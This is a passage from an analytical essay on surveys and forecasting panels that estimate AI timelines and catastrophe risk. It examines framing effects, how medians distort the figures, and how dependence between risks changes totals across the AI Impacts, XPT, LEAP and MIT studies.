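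Such a pair of answers isn't automatically incoherent, because the respondent might doubt that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist. Some respondents' answers about timing would limit how much this doubt could explain. If a respondent gives 90% to high-level machine intelligence within 40 years and 5% to an extremely bad outcome if it exists, futures with the machines can account for at most 4.5 percentage points of their answer to the general question, and futures without them for at most 10. Any answer above 14.5% would therefore be hard to defend. This limit is only approximate, because respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science when answering the timing question, and an early catastrophe would surely be one.

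The outcome question could also improve the comparison between the general and control groups. Two people who both gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome probably have similar views about AI. If, across such pairs, the person who got the control question still tends to give the higher answer, the wording explains the difference, not a few unusually pessimistic people who happened to be in the control group.

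Some respondents gave inconsistent answers within a single question. While cleaning the data on timing, Grace and colleagues found 196 people, about 7% of all respondents, who gave a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. These answers are inconsistent because anything that machines can do within 10 years they can also do within 20. Seven of these people gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the question had asked them to divide the future into separate periods. The researchers treated the inconsistent answers as errors and removed them. They could not filter the extinction answers in the same way because each person gave only one number.

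### Every task and every occupation

The gap is much larger in forecasts of when machines will overtake humans. In 2023, the combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2047. The combined forecast of 774 others gave "full automation of labor", the same milestone for occupations, an even chance only by 2116. The gap was 69 years, compared with about 77 in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

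Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers as people typed them. The median answers in 2023 were:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
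| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers gave full automation of labor a fifth of the probability they gave high-level machine intelligence, even though it had ten more years to happen. If occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. In that case, as with loss of control, researchers gave more probability to the event that implies the other.

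Dependence may help to explain these answers, though it can't make them coherent. Both questions are about when the last of many things becomes possible, which depends heavily on whether they become possible together. Suppose there were only ten occupations, each with a 50% chance of being automatable by 2047. If a single breakthrough would make all ten automatable, there is a 50% chance that all ten will be automatable by 2047. If each occupation needs its own breakthrough, independent of the others, the chance is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

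Suppose also that each occupation has the same chance of becoming automatable every year until it does. An even chance by 2047, 24 years after the survey, then means that the probability that it isn't yet automatable halves every 24 years. For there to be a 50% chance that all ten independent occupations are automatable, each must have a 93% chance, because 0.93^10 is about 0.5. Reaching 93% takes nearly 94 years, until 2117. The close match with the survey's 2116 is a coincidence, since five occupations would have given 2094 and twenty would have given 2140. Still, people who agree about every occupation could give dates this far apart just because they make different assumptions about dependence.

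One hypothesis is that the wording changes the kind of future people imagine. "Every task" may suggest one very general machine that can suddenly do everything. The occupation question may suggest jobs being automated one after another, especially because respondents had first considered particular jobs and named one that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most popular choice. On this account, people don't have a settled view about whether the abilities will arrive together, and the gap would be a framing effect caused by each question leading them to assume a different degree of dependence.

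There is no direct evidence for this yet. A researcher could test it by asking both groups how soon the remaining jobs would follow once machines can do half of them. People who received the task question should expect the rest to follow quickly, and those who received the occupation question should expect a long wait.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Besides the task group's instruction to assume no major disruption to science and the occupation group's warm-up on particular jobs, they suggest two possible causes based on testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not about tasks, or they may estimate when employers will actually replace workers, even though the question says "think feasibility, not adoption". In the journal version, they add that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected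 than the definitions suggest.

The instruction about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the answers. The mean probability of automating every task within 20 years was 34.7%, compared with 12.3% for every occupation. If the two events are the same and a disruption would rule both out, respondents would have to put the probability of a disruption at about 65% to produce this gap. It is hard to believe that AI researchers thought science was that likely to break down by 2043.

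The adoption explanation is more plausible, because replacing every surgeon takes much longer than building a machine that could. It might also explain why Adamczewski found that the occupation forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, while the task forecasts show no such split. Perhaps some people answered about feasibility and others about adoption. But the same split could appear if some people expect jobs to be automated together and others expect them to be automated one at a time.

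Later writers sometimes miss what is odd about the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. That definition would make the gap unsurprising, since machines could master most professions decades before they master all of them. Adamczewski also found that six of the seven papers that cited either forecast gave only the one for tasks, so their readers would not have seen the second date.

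### Asking for a year or for a probability

Some large gaps in the timing answers can't be explained by dependence. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years when AI Impacts asked for a number of years, and after 34 years when it asked for probabilities.

Both formats here cover a single milestone, defined the same way. Each person's beliefs about it can be drawn as a curve of probability rising over time, and respondents in both formats give points on that curve. If the curve reaches 50% after 20 years, the chance within 20 years is 50%. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%.

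Medians can't explain the difference here. If half of a group have curves that reach 50% by year 20, half of them give a probability of at least 50% for that year, so the two medians have to match. Adamczewski relies on this property to combine the two formats. The definition of the milestone can't explain the difference either, because it also appears for much simpler milestones. When asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent gave 50%. Among those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or an earlier year.

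Asking for probabilities instead of years has produced later forecasts in every round since 2016. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and give them equal weight. Adamczewski also favors combining answers from different wordings, but concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. Switching between years and probabilities doubled the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence, so wording could also explain why the mean answer for loss of control was a fifth higher than the mean for AI advances in general, even if respondents had no unusual views about catastrophe.

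## Total catastrophe risk and the share assigned to AI in forecasting panels

The AI Impacts extinction questions concern only AI, so the answers can't show how the risk from AI compares with the risk from other dangers. Two forecasting panels, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026, covered both.

### The total and its parts in the tournament

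The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the tournament first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, debated the forecasts, wrote up their reasons and revised their answers until October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so for the long-range questions the organizers scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. This rewarded careful thought about each question but gave participants no reason to check that their answers to different questions were consistent.

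The median forecasts for human extinction by 2100, with those of a separate sample of the public, were:

| Group | Any cause | AI | AI figure divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Public | 5% | 2% | 40% |

The expert row mixes two groups, because the 6% is the median for experts of every kind while the 3% comes from 29 AI specialists. AI's share also depends heavily on the date. For the superforecasters, AI's share of the extinction risk was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2050.

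Hadshar also lists the superforecasters' medians for the other causes. The pathogen figures come from a survey held after the tournament because the funders worried that open discussion of pathogens could spread dangerous ideas. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
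| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 9.05% | 1% |

Extinction forecasts are poorly suited to detecting dependence between risks, because humanity can die out only once. If a nuclear war kills everyone, AI can't do so later, even if the two risks share a driver. Apart from disasters with two causes at once, the separate probabilities should therefore add up to the total probability of extinction, whatever a forecaster believes about shared drivers. Here they add up to less than half of that total.

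Several catastrophes can happen in one century, so dependence could show up in the other column. If the five figures came from one person who considered the risks independent, the total would be 7.8%. If the other four catastrophes happened only in futures with a nuclear catastrophe, it would be 4%. The superforecasters' total of 9.05% is higher than even the sum of the five figures, so no dependence among the five causes could produce it. Some forecasters probably counted causes missing from the list, such as climate change or something nobody has thought of yet. They could have expected a lot of overlap among the five and still given a total above the sum.

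Medians can also produce such a gap by themselves. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted each participant's extinction forecasts into a constant yearly risk, left out answers of exactly zero, and pooled the superforecasters with the experts. The median yearly risks from AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to 50% of the median for any cause. The corresponding means add up to 90% of the mean for any cause, even without pathogens. (Yearly risks this small approximately add if they are independent.) The missing half therefore seems to come largely from using medians. But the means depend heavily on a few pessimists, and many of the less worried forecasters may still have reserved some risk for unlisted causes.

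Grilo's geometric means give a better estimate of AI's share than the medians do. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so if the same people answered both questions, dividing the geometric mean for AI by the one for all causes gives the geometric mean of the shares that individuals assign to AI. Very nearly the same people answered both, and the result is 40%.

The experts' medians for individual risks also add up to less than their figure for total risk, though the gap is smaller. AI at 3%, engineered pathogens at 1%, natural pathogens at 0.01% and nuclear weapons at 0.55% (a figure from a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement) add up to about 4.6%, compared with 6% for any cause. The numbers come from different specialists, and only seven people gave the pathogen figures.

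Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that those specialists rated extinction from an engineered pathogen a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet expected fewer large attacks with biological weapons. The specialists' median forecast for the number of attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes to disaster, or that the experts had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If they didn't connect the two, comparing totals with parts can't reveal their beliefs about dependence, because they didn't use those beliefs in their answers. If they were thinking of AI, some of the same disasters may be counted in two rows of the table.

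The one clear link the tournament found between the risks was a correlation across participants. Those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suggests that they may disagree about how fragile the world is in general. A forecaster who is unsure how fragile it is should treat the risks as positively dependent, because greater fragility would make each of them more likely.

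### The same question in odds

The public sample consisted of 912 college graduates whom the institute recruited online. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes how the institute later asked the same group a different form of the question. Respondents first saw eight to ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

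| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| AI figure divided by total | 40% | 50% | |

As the limits on a total showed, dependence between risks can't produce a fall this large.

AI's share stayed near half while estimates of total risk fell sharply. People may know the relative sizes of the risks even when they have little idea of the absolute ones, but the stable share could also come from how they chose their numbers. When the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on offer. Someone with no view about how AI compares with nuclear war could give that number for both total risk and AI risk, which puts AI's share at 100%, or halve it for AI, which puts the share at 50%.

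Those people may just have meant "very unlikely", and people can use a percentage just as loosely. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said in an interview that she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

Even a reliable estimate of AI's share would reveal little about dependence between risks. The person who answered 10%, 10% and 12% implied an 80% chance of the second catastrophe if the first happens, which is eight times the 10% they gave it overall. If all three answers were divided by a million, the implied conditional probability would still be 80%, but it would be eight million times the second catastrophe's overall probability. A change of format that shrinks every answer in proportion can therefore make moderate dependence look near-total, even though nobody has changed their mind about how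 the risks are connected.

As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, so it is unknown whether they would react as the public did. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement agreed, but pointed out that the effect on the public was millionfold, so superforecasters could be far less affected and still lower their answers a thousandfold.

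The tournament data give the employee some support. Participants answered in percentages but were still willing to give tiny numbers, and people who already felt free to type 0.0001% have less need of a new format. In Grilo's figures for extinction from AI, the yearly risk at the 95th percentile is 489,000 times the risk at the 5th, and seven of 163 people answered exactly zero.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that researchers who type 5% mean something far smaller. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that someone with 0.0001% in mind who felt they had to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to give a tiny number. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers, but their estimates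 should be lower if seeing examples of rare events reduced people's estimates. Grace adds that this effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

The point about whole numbers is weaker than it seems. The graduates' median answer for total extinction was 5%, and the same group then gave 1 in 15 million, the kind of drop Grace finds hard to picture. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI is also flawed, because people who consider AI dangerous are more likely to think about it. The many answers of 10% and above are harder to explain away, and they are a good reason not to assume that the AI Impacts medians would fall as sharply as the public's did.

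The forecasters' record so far doesn't show which level is right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on these questions, which were all short-range and covered subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy.

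### AI's share in a slow future and a rapid one

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. For the AI experts, the figures were 6% and 2%. Hadshar reads this as a sharp rise in AI risk, but the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, is about "human extinction" with no cause specified. Without any assumption about AI, the medians for extinction from any cause had also been 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Participants may have understood from the context that the question was about AI. If they didn't, the apparent rise could come entirely from comparing extinction from any cause with extinction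 from AI alone.

Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids this problem because the questions distinguish AI-related catastrophes from all catastrophes. It uses the same threshold for a catastrophe as the tournament. The scenarios describe AI progress up to 2030, and the median expert answered as follows:

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
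| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | | 15% |
| AI's share of the total by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

The experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher if AI progress is rapid until 2030 than if it is slow, the same ratio as for 2050. They seem to think that a slow start makes a lasting difference, even though it would leave seventy years to catch up before 2100. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

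The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent and then took the median, which is better than dividing one median by another. Its summary doesn't give the risk of catastrophe from any cause under slow progress, but if the 2% risk of an AI-related catastrophe is about 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%. That leaves 4.7% for futures with a catastrophe but no AI-related one. With rapid progress, the same subtraction gives 15% − 10% = 5%.

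So the remainder is close to 5% in both scenarios. A simple interpretation is that the world has a fixed background risk from wars, pandemics and asteroids, and faster AI progress adds a new risk to it. On that interpretation, the speed of AI progress would not link AI catastrophes to the others, because it would affect only the AI ones.

The estimate is rough. If "about 30%" could be anything from 25% to 35%, the remainder with slow progress is between 3.7% and 6%. Using medians adds more uncertainty, because the median total can't be calculated from the median AI risk and the median share. For example, three experts might give AI-related catastrophe 1%, 2% and 6%, and any catastrophe 10%, 2.5% and 20%. Their median AI risk would also be 2% and their median share 30%, but their median total would be 10%, not 6.7%. The institute could settle this by publishing the any-cause answers for slow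 progress or, better still, the median of the experts' individual remainders.

The remainder is also smaller than the risk of a non-AI catastrophe, because a future with both kinds of catastrophe counts toward the AI figure. If the two kinds are independent for a given speed of AI progress, the risk of a non-AI catastrophe is about 4.8% with slow progress and 5.6% with rapid progress. If every AI catastrophe comes with a separate non-AI one, such as a nuclear war between the survivors, the figures are 6.7% and 15%. A constant remainder is therefore compatible with a non-AI risk that is about the same at both speeds and with one that is more than twice as high when progress is rapid.

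### Which catastrophes count as AI-related

The experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share disagreed and considered the main non-AI routes substantial risks even without AI.

These two groups may disagree more about labels than about the future. In an invented example, two experts both expect a 15% total risk, made up of 5% for AI systems acting against human interests, 5% for wars and pandemics in which people use AI, and 5% for disasters in which AI plays no part. One counts the middle group as AI-related and reports an AI share of 67%. The other counts only the first group and reports 33%. They agree on the probability of each kind of disaster, and neither has said whether one disaster makes another more likely.

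The institute's summary describes the catastrophe as both "directly caused by AI" and "AI-related", and it doesn't explain how to classify a war that people start and fight with AI. How such wars are classified greatly affects the background risk that appears fixed.

On a broad reading, every catastrophe to which AI contributes is AI-related. The remainder then contains only disasters without any AI involvement, and there is little reason to expect the speed of AI progress to affect those. We should therefore expect the remainder to stay at 5% even if rapid progress makes wars and pandemics much more likely. On a strict reading, an AI-assisted war belongs in the remainder, which should grow with rapid progress if AI makes such wars more likely. A constant remainder would then be evidence that the experts don't expect this, or that they expect AI to prevent about as many other disasters as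 it helps to cause.

Some experts may also have labelled disasters differently in the two scenarios. If advanced AI were widespread, a pandemic that would have happened anyway might involve an AI system, and a forecaster might then call it AI-related. Relabelling would raise AI's share of the risk but not the total, and the total appears to rise from about 7% with slow AI progress to 15% with rapid progress. If the estimate for slow progress is about right, the experts do think catastrophe is more likely when progress is rapid.

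The any-cause total is the safest figure for judging how much the speed of AI progress matters, because nobody has to decide what caused the catastrophe. But comparing that total between slower and faster progress doesn't measure all the risk that AI adds. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the panel's slow scenario already assumes contested advances, such as robots that can do some household work, so it still includes further AI progress.

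### One driver behind several harms

In Wave 9, the median expert was also more pessimistic about other harms if AI progress was rapid. The forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Without any assumption about AI, the experts expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two, China and Russia, through 2040. With rapid progress, they saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. Respondents who expected more backsliding argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

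Someone who gives these answers and doesn't know how fast AI will progress should treat the harms as positively dependent. Let w be the probability of rapid progress, with slow progress as the only alternative. Let a and b be the probabilities of two harms, A and B, in each scenario. If the harms are independent within each scenario, then:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = w(1 − w)(a_rapid − a_slow)(b_rapid − b_slow)

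The left side is zero when the harms are independent. The right side is positive if rapid progress raises both probabilities, and negative if it raises one and lowers the other. The right side is also zero if w is 0 or 1, just as the two houses in the flood plain became independent once the state of the river was known.

In 2025 the average expert on the panel gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, according to *Introducing LEAP*. Leaving out the futures in between, these become 45% and 55%. The probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is then 5.6%. If the chance of backsliding is 25% with rapid progress and 10%, an invented figure, with slow progress, the overall chance of backsliding is about 17%. Learning that an AI-related catastrophe was going to happen would raise the probability of rapid progress from 45% to 80%, and therefore the chance of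 backsliding from about 17% to 22%.

The dependence is therefore positive but modest, even though an AI-related catastrophe is five times as likely in one scenario as in the other. Such a catastrophe is good evidence of rapid progress, but backsliding is still far from certain under rapid progress. Backsliding is weaker evidence of an AI-related catastrophe, raising its chance from 5.6% to 7.4%.

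The harms might also affect each other directly, which these scenario questions can't show. An authoritarian government, for instance, might be more willing to use dangerous AI weapons. An early disaster might instead make a later, larger one less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to trigger protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

### Acting on the driver or on one route

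A shared driver changes which measures do the most good. In the earlier example of five risks of 10% each, removing one risk entirely has very different effects on the total:

| Invented case | Chance of at least one catastrophe | After removing one of the five risks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 34% |
| Shared driver | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Always coincide | 10% | 10% |

With the shared driver, removing one risk hardly lowers the total, because in most futures where that catastrophe would have happened, another one happens anyway. Halving the chance of the driver, from 20% to 10%, halves the total to 9.7%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid any catastrophe this century should therefore prefer measures against the driver. The case for removing a single risk is stronger for someone who cares about the number of catastrophes. Doing so lowers the expected number from 0.5 to 0.4 in every row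 of the table, though halving the chance of the driver would lower it further, to 0.25.

Similarly, the Wave 9 medians imply that moving ten percentage points of probability from rapid to slow progress would lower the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 by 0.8 points and reduce expected cybercrime losses in 2031 by very roughly $2.4 billion. It should also make democratic backsliding less likely. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, might prevent an engineered pandemic but would not reduce cybercrime or democratic backsliding.

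This calculation assumes that slowing AI down would produce the slow future the experts had in mind, but they were not asked whether it would. Some may have associated rapid progress with an arms race or weak regulation, and either could keep the risk high even if progress slowed. The difference between the two conditional forecasts can therefore overstate how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk.

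Slowing progress would also mean giving up benefits. In the panel's next wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* links rapid progress to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that are currently impossible to eradicate and a ten-year increase in life expectancy. Measures against one route can leave those benefits intact, as can some that address several. If rapid progress is dangerous mainly because it leaves too little time to adapt, as forecasters on both sides wrote, governments could reduce several risks by preparing earlier, without slowing AI.

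AI's share of the total is a poor guide to how much of a safety budget should go to AI. The tournament's participants didn't divide money in proportion to risk. When superforecasters were asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on avoiding existential risks, they gave the most to AI, although they considered a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as short of funds at the time. When they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they gave the most to nuclear risk.

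How experts classify risks also affects what the share assigned to AI implies for spending. An expert who counts an AI-designed pandemic as AI-related might attribute two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI and still want to spend much of a budget for reducing catastrophic risk on vaccines.

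## Adding up separate estimates for twenty-four AI risks

The two forecasting panels treated AI as a single cause of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues divided it into 24 risks and asked about each one separately, but they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 would lead to a catastrophe by 2030. Their figures are consistent with any probability from about one in five to near certainty.

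### How the experts rated each risk

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each expert chose the fields they knew and rated only the risks in those fields, an average of about eight risks each. So each risk had a different group of raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

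MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was "to occur from" a given risk. Experts answered by dividing 100 points among the levels. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk gets 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, in that order, so the chance of catastrophic harm is 5%.

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and a risk that could cause several of them is rated by the worst. Catastrophic harms include a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, a power failure across several countries, a worldwide collapse of democracy, and a total surveillance state.

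These are the mean probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity, first without new safeguards ("business as usual") and then with them:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
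| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe under business as usual. With safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

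### What the total could be

All the totals below are calculations from the published figures, not findings of the study.

If the risks are independent and have the lowest probabilities the headline results allow (10% for 18 risks and 5% for the other six), the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or about 11%. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is then about 89%. Using the actual figures for the five risks in the table raises it to 93%.

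At the other extreme, the other risks might cause catastrophes only in futures where dangerous capabilities also cause one. The total would then be 21.5%, the lowest consistent with the separate estimates.

A shared driver can produce almost any total in between. Suppose some condition, perhaps very fast AI progress, has a 25% chance of occurring, and none of the 24 catastrophes can happen without it. For the published averages to hold, each risk must be four times as likely when the driver is present, which means 86% for dangerous capabilities and 40% for a risk that averages 10%. With risks this high, at least one catastrophe is practically certain if the driver occurs, so the total is 25%, the same as the probability of the driver. A driver with a 50% chance gives a total of 50%.

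The sum of the 24 probabilities is at least 2.5, and this is the expected number of risks that reach the catastrophic level, whatever the dependence between them. A lower total therefore means that more has to go wrong at once:

| Assumption | At least one catastrophe | Average number of risks at the catastrophic level, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 risks independent | 93% | 2.7 |
| Complete overlap within each of the study's seven groups of risks, independence between groups | 64% | 3.9 |
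| Shared driver with a 50% chance | 50% | 5 |
| Shared driver with a 25% chance | 25% | 10 |
| As much overlap as possible | 21.5% | 11.6 |

(The table assumes 10% for 13 of the risks without a published figure above and 5% for the other six.)

The last column shows why the lowest totals are hard to accept if each catastrophe is a separate disaster. Someone who puts the total at 25% has to believe that if any catastrophe happens, an average of ten will happen within five years. That is much easier to believe if one disaster can count under many headings.

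Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that their results don't imply a high probability of at least one catastrophe. They explain that they did not assess this probability (which they call a "joint probability", but is called the total here) and that catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated". Positive dependence would indeed bring the total below 93%. But a little dependence would hardly lower it, and even the lowest possible total is more than one in five within five years, which most people would call high for a catastrophe.

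In the study's scenarios, new safeguards would make all 24 risks less severe. Uncertainty about whether governments and companies will adopt them is therefore a shared driver, but it creates little dependence between the risks. With safeguards, the published figures give a total of at least 81% if the risks are independent. Someone who considers the scenarios with and without safeguards equally likely, and the risks independent within each, would put the total at about 87%. If this person learned that dangerous capabilities were going to cause a catastrophe, their probability of one from weapons and cyberattacks would rise only from 16.5% to 17.8%. The total could be near 25% only if the risks shared a driver with a far stronger effect than the safeguards the experts imagined.

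Disagreement between the experts complicates all of these totals. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the extreme outcomes. Suppose half of the experts gave every risk twice its published mean, the other half gave every risk zero, and all of them treated the risks as independent. The first half would put the total above 99% and the second half would put it at zero, for a mean of about 50%. A driver with a 50% chance would give the same total, even though no expert in the example believes in one.

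The minimum of 21.5% isn't quite certain either, because it comes from the 120 or so people who rated dangerous capabilities, and experts in other fields might have given that risk a lower estimate. The researchers have published the data, so anyone could calculate the limits for each expert separately, using only the risks that person rated. This would show the range of totals consistent with each expert's estimates, though only for about eight risks at a time.

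### One disaster under several headings

The 24 estimates could overlap because the experts counted one disaster several times, or because they expect separate disasters in the same futures.

The study is inconsistent about whether its categories allow double counting. Its supplementary material describes them as designed to be mutually exclusive. But according to the footnote that places an AI-assisted bioweapon under two headings, the taxonomy only lists each documented risk under its most relevant category.

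The experts' written comments show that they sometimes counted the same events under different risks. One expert counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine under dangerous capabilities. Another counted deaths from AI disinformation in the same war under disinformation. A third mentioned the cost of the war, perhaps a trillion dollars, under the loss of a shared sense of reality. Scams also appear under both fraud and false information, and in each case an expert considered them expensive enough to be catastrophic. The researchers chose which comments to excerpt, so the excerpts can't show how common this overlap was.

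Some of the twenty-four risks are causes of others. An expert who gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe called it "a direct cause of other harms". Others described competitive dynamics as "upstream" of many risks and the interaction of many AI agents as "more a catalyst" than a risk of its own. Missing regulation can kill a million people only through some other means, such as a weapon or an epidemic, so a catastrophe counted under governance failure will almost always belong under a second risk too. One expert said that the risks that follow from lack of transparency capture its effects better, but still gave it a small probability of harm.

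If the risks are independent, removing these four headings lowers the total only from 93% to about 89%. Double counting brings the total down to about 25% only if it affects most of the list.

Dangerous capabilities should be the broadest heading, because its definition covers mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with human ones) and plain failures. It therefore seems to include catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks, as well as those from misalignment, which has its own heading and a probability of about 17%. But if it includes both, the estimates don't fit together. Weapons and cyberattacks have a probability of 21.0%, nearly all of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, so almost every catastrophe from misalignment would also have to be one in which people deliberately used AI as a weapon.

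As in the AI Impacts result, a part was rated more likely than the whole, but the mismatch is less certain here because the confidence intervals are wide and three different groups of specialists rated the three headings. People who study weapons may be more worried about weapons than people who study AI capabilities in general are. In any case, the experts don't seem to have treated the categories as parts and wholes.

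### Separate disasters with a shared driver

Saeri and colleagues also give reasons to expect distinct disasters to occur together. They point out that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. If a developer released such a model without adequate safeguards, all three dangers would increase at once, and the resulting disasters could have different perpetrators and victims.

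The paper describes another link between AI developers and governments, the two groups that the experts hold most responsible for safety. Competition makes caution expensive for developers and gives them a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Both groups may therefore fail at the same time, when one ought to make up for the other's failure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, adds that many sectors of the economy face "overlapping risks" as AI becomes part of their important decisions. For example, a bank that relies on AI could suffer fraud and system failures in the same year.

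Double counting and a shared driver can produce the same 24 probabilities, and so the same total, even though the outcomes are very different. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to make a virus that kills two million people, and experts would count it under weapons, dangerous capabilities, governance failure and competitive dynamics. One disaster has brought four risks to the catastrophic level, and stopping the laboratory would have prevented all four. If a shared driver instead leads to a pandemic, a financial crash, a power failure and a coup, stopping the laboratory prevents only the pandemic. Emergency services would also have to deal with four crises at once.

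A catastrophe could also arise from several harms that are tolerable on their own. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores a future in which AI causes a series of harms, such as disinformation and a growing concentration of wealth and power, that make one another worse until they amount to a catastrophe. It is unclear where an expert should count such a catastrophe when estimating the harm from each risk separately. Counting it under every risk that contributed to it would inflate the sum. But if the expert leaves it out everywhere because no single risk was enough to cause it, any total calculated from the 24 answers will be too low.

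One expert faced this choice when commenting on toxic content. The expert thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years, because that would also take something like a widespread collapse of institutions, but gave the combination a small probability. If many experts reasoned this way, the estimates of about 5% for the milder risks mostly cover futures in which something worse has already happened, so they add little to the total.

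### A direct question about a smaller disaster

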